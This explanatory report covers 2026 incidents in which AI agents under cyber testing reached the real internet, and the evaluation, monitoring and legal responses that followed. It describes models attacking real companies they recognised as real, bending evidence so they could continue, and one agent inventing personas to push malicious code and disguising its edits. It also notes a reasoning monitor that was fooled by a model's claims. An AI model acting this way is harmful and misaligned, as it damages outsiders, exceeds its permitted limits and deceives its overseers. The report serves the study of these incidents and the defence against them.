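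An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the explanation from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before that training, the same model did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

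### Do measured abilities carry over to real systems?

OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in cyber tests "do apply in real-world settings". The break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence for this than a benchmark score. Without seeing Hugging Face's source code, the agents found unknown flaws in software that real companies used and combined them into an attack that no person directed. Hugging Face also had a security team, whereas many cyber ranges have no defenders, but the team stopped the agents only after they had got in.

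The incident is weaker evidence of what a single agent can do. The agents shared discoveries for days, and some had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. They also used credentials that users had left exposed online. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work, so outsiders can't compare its usual test scores with what it did. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are public, but its agents mainly built on what others had found. For example, one repeated an attack that the research model had already developed.

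In the cases at Irregular, Claude used basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords, so its success is little evidence of advanced skill. But it got into real companies, and the first two that Anthropic contacted had not noticed. Developers should consider this before they treat a model's failure on the hardest challenges as grounds for ruling out serious harm, since many real targets are much easier.

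### Was it an operational failure?

All the incidents at Irregular had the same cause. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effect. The fictional company it was meant to attack shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where 15 systems installed it before the registry removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000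 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more to blame than the models, which had followed their instructions while working from a false premise. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had also reached the internet at Irregular after testers told them they couldn't. Again a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site. Because models from two companies made the same mistake in the same environment, the environment was probably a large part of the cause.

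But Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs even though it recognised that the system was real, so mistaking the target for a simulation does not explain its actions. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

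Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident that the July search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It concluded that the incidents were serious but not a new kind of misalignment, because each model had worked alone on its assigned task and had not tried to avoid oversight.

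### How much did the false statement matter?

To find out why Mythos 5 had continued, Anthropic replayed the run from several points and changed what the model saw. One set of replays started when the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful action stayed at about 45%.

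If the model had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that it was real should have made the model more careful, but it didn't. However, when Anthropic added a line saying that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Accurate instructions might therefore have prevented the incident, even though the false ones don't fully explain it.

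Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the difference to the model's context, especially its tendency to continue with a plan once it has started. But the copies also weren't given the false statement about internet access, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that statement from the effect of the model's earlier choices.

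The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic saw it as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model continued its attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The lower rate is encouraging, but it is unclear how well either rate predicts what the models would do on a real network.

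The evidence supports blaming both the set-up and the models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But taking them offline would only have prevented the damage, not fixed the models' faults. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

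### AISI's test, where internet access was deliberate

AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, which AISI had never seen in a test. Published cyber scores mostly measure attacks on software, so they would not have revealed this ability or tendency.

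AISI said its set-up only partly explained the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

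The differences between models also support AISI's view. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. If the set-up alone explained the actions, the models should have behaved more alike.

These percentages are too rough to measure each model because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In part of its run, Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single long line of activity by one agent.

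AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it. AISI regards the behaviour as new and thinks a more capable agent might succeed where this one failed.

### Smaller cases in October

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that Anthropic judged much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal effects. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

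A month earlier, Anthropic had argued that the behaviour at Irregular was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyber-attack. The October cases were far milder, so they don't contradict this, but they show that models may disregard smaller restrictions outside the unusual conditions of the Irregular tests. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

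### Realism against containment

A test predicts real attacks better when the targets look real and the model has the resources of a real attacker, such as internet access. Both also make the test more dangerous. Realistic details make it harder for a model to tell a simulated company from a real one, and internet access lets it reach the real one. Testers had accepted this risk when models were weaker, and AISI admitted that it had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved.

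Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations offline by default and to check the configuration before each evaluation. Before a test, the model should try to break out of the environment under close supervision, and stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should confirm that every task is solvable. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes beyond the permitted limits. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the testers to see whether they can reliably detect and stop such runs.

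Anthropic also wants testers to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

This is a sensible change, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that it will not be enough. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An instruction at the start might work better than a reminder given once the model is already misbehaving, but its effect could still fade over such a long run.

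Testers therefore also need well-designed monitoring. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

OpenAI concentrated on isolation. It removed the package service from the environment where the incident began, moved high-risk work into separate virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It also requires the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all evaluations where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

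OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they attempted ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. Testers could adopt these instructions to make their tests safer, but OpenAI did not report how they affect the model's score. If the instructions also make a model give up on legitimate approaches, the score will understate what an attacker could do with the model.

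AISI still considers internet access appropriate in some tests. It is adding detailed network controls to its ranges, and testers must now justify each decision to allow access. This keeps tests more realistic than Anthropic's October decision does, but it relies on controls that have to work every time. A mostly offline environment can also fail, as OpenAI's did when agents used the one service they could reach to get out.

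### Did any result change?

Anthropic's explanation of its own cases was the only published conclusion that changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not revise any published score, classification or release decision in their accounts of the incidents.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed it from its list of evaluations. The results OpenAI published in September came from a revised version of the benchmark, so they are new measurements, not corrections. The July runs are a poor measure of the intended skill because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a flag however the agent got it.

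Seven runs are too few to affect Anthropic's averages much, but they were poor measurements because in several of them the model had trouble reaching its intended target. When Anthropic reported the incidents in July, it did not say whether models in other runs had used the open connection harmlessly, for example to look up an answer. If many did, the effect on its scores could be larger than that of the seven runs alone.

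There was more disagreement about how to classify the models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Their case was reasonable, because a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. However, the threshold describes a model, and many agents carried out this attack, working with shared findings and exposed credentials.

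OpenAI promised in July to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. In its August account, it wrote that Astra-class models might have Critical abilities, but it treated Astra's capabilities separately from the incident and did not announce a level for the research model. It classified Astra as Critical in September.

OpenAI said that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale with its usual safeguards. The incidents affected the timing of later work more than they affected earlier decisions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping.

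## Who outside the developer can check the result?

Outside testers sometimes get less reassuring results than the developer. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September 2026, a few weeks after the launch, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people later install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The findings can both be true because the simulations put the model in different situations, but someone who had only OpenAI's results would not have known about AISI's finding.

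None of the main outside testers can stop a release, and they usually depend on the developer for access to unreleased models. The European Commission, however, has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

### The testers and their access

AISI works with developers through voluntary partnerships. It publishes its cyber results under its own name, and it has tested whether companies' internal monitors would catch a misbehaving model. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In one such study, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

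To test unreleased closed models, AISI depends on the goodwill of the developers and the US government. The Trump administration asked American companies not to share new models with AISI before release. It has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, also relies on agreements with developers. It made its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*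 reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then and that the agreements can include tests of models with reduced safeguards.

The public now learns little from this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by the government. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to change or soften its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes no research.

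The company Irregular tests models for their developers. It publishes its assessments, including results that show no progress, such as Astra's evasion score. But it depends on good relations with those developers and has no say in what they do with the results.

### What METR agreed to

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually clear about the terms under which METR tested the model. METR received the final version, a version with its guard rails removed, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to its harness and answered questions about risk.

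In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

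METR's conclusion about Sol rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have used that right to block the conclusion.

METR thinks it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and considers the arrangement an excellent step forward. Testers would see much less without confidentiality, but a contract could protect secrets without giving the developer a veto over conclusions. As long as the developer has a veto, even one it has never used, readers can't know whether an unfavourable report would have been published.

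### Too little time, and a shared point of failure

Some outside testers now get little time to test. This particularly limits their checks for cheating, because they can do most of those checks only after the runs finish.

Suppose testers have one week to do 200 runs of ten hours each, and can do 20 at a time. The runs take 100 hours, or just over four days. If 80 of them pass and each transcript takes half an hour to read, three people need nearly two working days to check the passes. If the testers then find a loophole that affects a quarter of the tasks, repeating those 50 runs takes another 30 hours. That is slightly more time than they have left, and they would still have to read the new transcripts.

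Testers who don't have time to repair a faulty task and run it again can report a score they don't trust, leave out the affected tasks, or publish after the release. Publishing late is the most honest choice, but the developer will have made its release decision without the corrected result. Automated review and reading transcripts as they arrive both help, but neither gives testers time for the repair and rerun.

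Developers also share contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Irregular, and models from both companies reached the internet from its test environment. If each environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that two developers both get faulty results is 0.25% when they use separate environments and 5% when they share one. Two similar scores are therefore weaker confirmation when they come from the same contractor.

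A shared environment makes models easier to compare, and one customer's discovery can alert the others. OpenAI disclosed its cases at Irregular five days after Anthropic disclosed three. Developers could keep these advantages and reduce the risk by having a second tester use its own environment to repeat the tests that matter most to a release.

### What European law requires of a test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, using up-to-date evaluation methods that include adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that these risks include cyber offence.

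A Code of Practice contains most of the detail on how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

Signatories to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and run lighter evaluations throughout its development and use. They must also describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects their decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text of the Code. Signatories report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

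The Code does set requirements for validity. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, which is based on the Code, lists three standards for evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test lacks internal validity if a fault in the test produced the result, as when a scorer marks a failed attack as successful. It lacks external validity if the result doesn't hold in the real world, which is a risk when the simulated network has no defenders. A test is reproducible if repeating it gives consistent results.

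These are the right standards, but they are too general to specify how many transcripts a tester should read or whether a pass by an unintended route counts. Developers could therefore do quite different amounts of checking and all claim to meet them.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), its signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, match the capabilities of likely attackers, and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. For a model near the frontier, a 15-minute limit on each attempt, as in Meta's test of Code World Model, would be hard to justify under these requirements.

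Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives examples of the access evaluators should get, such as chains of thought, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and activations, which are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. METR's list of what it received for Sol includes the first two but not activations.

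The second exception could become important because few organisations can test a frontier model's cyber-attack capabilities, and a developer might search in good faith without finding one in time. According to a European Commission workshop announcement, the AI Office has been working with experts on rules for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Strict rules would make outside evaluations more credible but could make evaluators harder to find.

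### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and it can order recalls. The Next Web quotes a lawyer who says that blocking a model evaluation is enough on its own for a fine. Before these powers took effect, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June.

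In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the summer's incidents, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

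Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

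The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exemption, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption seems strongest for the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. It is weaker for models already on sale, since the developer has continuing duties for them. The Commission can point out that the Code covers a model's development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the reach of the Act. The Act withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned field trial better than an escape from a simulated test. If the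 lawyers are right, the EU can't police tests that put outsiders at risk, even though it can police the release of a dangerous model.

### State laws, federal promises and bills in Congress

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false statements about these risks. The law doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it didn't use one.

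SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. It is doubtful whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify.

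New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report an incident within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

Federal testing is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

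The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Classifying a benchmark makes its answers less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks and faulty scorers like those they found in CVE-Bench.

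The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres do not depend on the developers for money and already have secure facilities. The proposal would give the government an informed second opinion, but would do little for public scrutiny if the results stayed classified.

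The administration has also obtained voluntary promises from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could keep its promise to hire one without any audit having been done.

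Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none of them is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with existing rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
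| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required; the developer must disclose any outside evaluators' role |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | The government would have to approve advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
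| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | The government would set up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would address METR's problem most directly, because evaluators inside a company would not need the company's permission to look. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and test environments have become outdated much faster than that.

### Who should investigate an incident?

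Three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the industry to learn from the case and called for more openness about how companies use AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript.

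On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The investigators still had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the warnings its staff missed in May.

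One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that if companies refuse, the law should require it for sufficiently serious incidents.

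METR itself had called for more thorough investigations in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it thinks investigators need:

- the models involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts or the original test environments
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour

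METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. It had already documented 44 incidents across several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Fully investigating all of them would be impractical, so a legal duty to investigate would need a severity threshold. SB 53's focus on death and injury would miss most incidents of this kind.

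### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The best reason to make outside testing compulsory is that, when testing is voluntary, a developer with an embarrassing result can delay access, narrow the scope or withhold permission to publish. Politics can also block access, as the US government's request to keep models from AISI shows. A legal right to test would remove some of this risk, especially if it came with a right to publish conclusions.

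A tester can publish the number of runs, the rules, the share of passes that reviewers rejected, and its conclusion without releasing exploits or task solutions. It has good reason to withhold those, because details of a successful attack could help criminals and published tasks can leak into training data.

Companies also worry about delay. A May draft of the US order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Waiting is harmful when the model could help defenders repair their software, and competitors may not wait. Testers can keep studying a hosted model after release, but an open-weight release can't be undone, so a longer wait is easier to justify for open-weight models. The objection hardly applies to incident investigations, where the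 harm has already happened.

The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), but the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Although AISI has no regulation to enforce, it has recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying unusually well for government and hiring quickly. Other governments could do the same, but they would compete with AISI and the developers for the same people. Until governments have more experts, a duty to test every new model could produce many quick evaluations and very few thorough ones.
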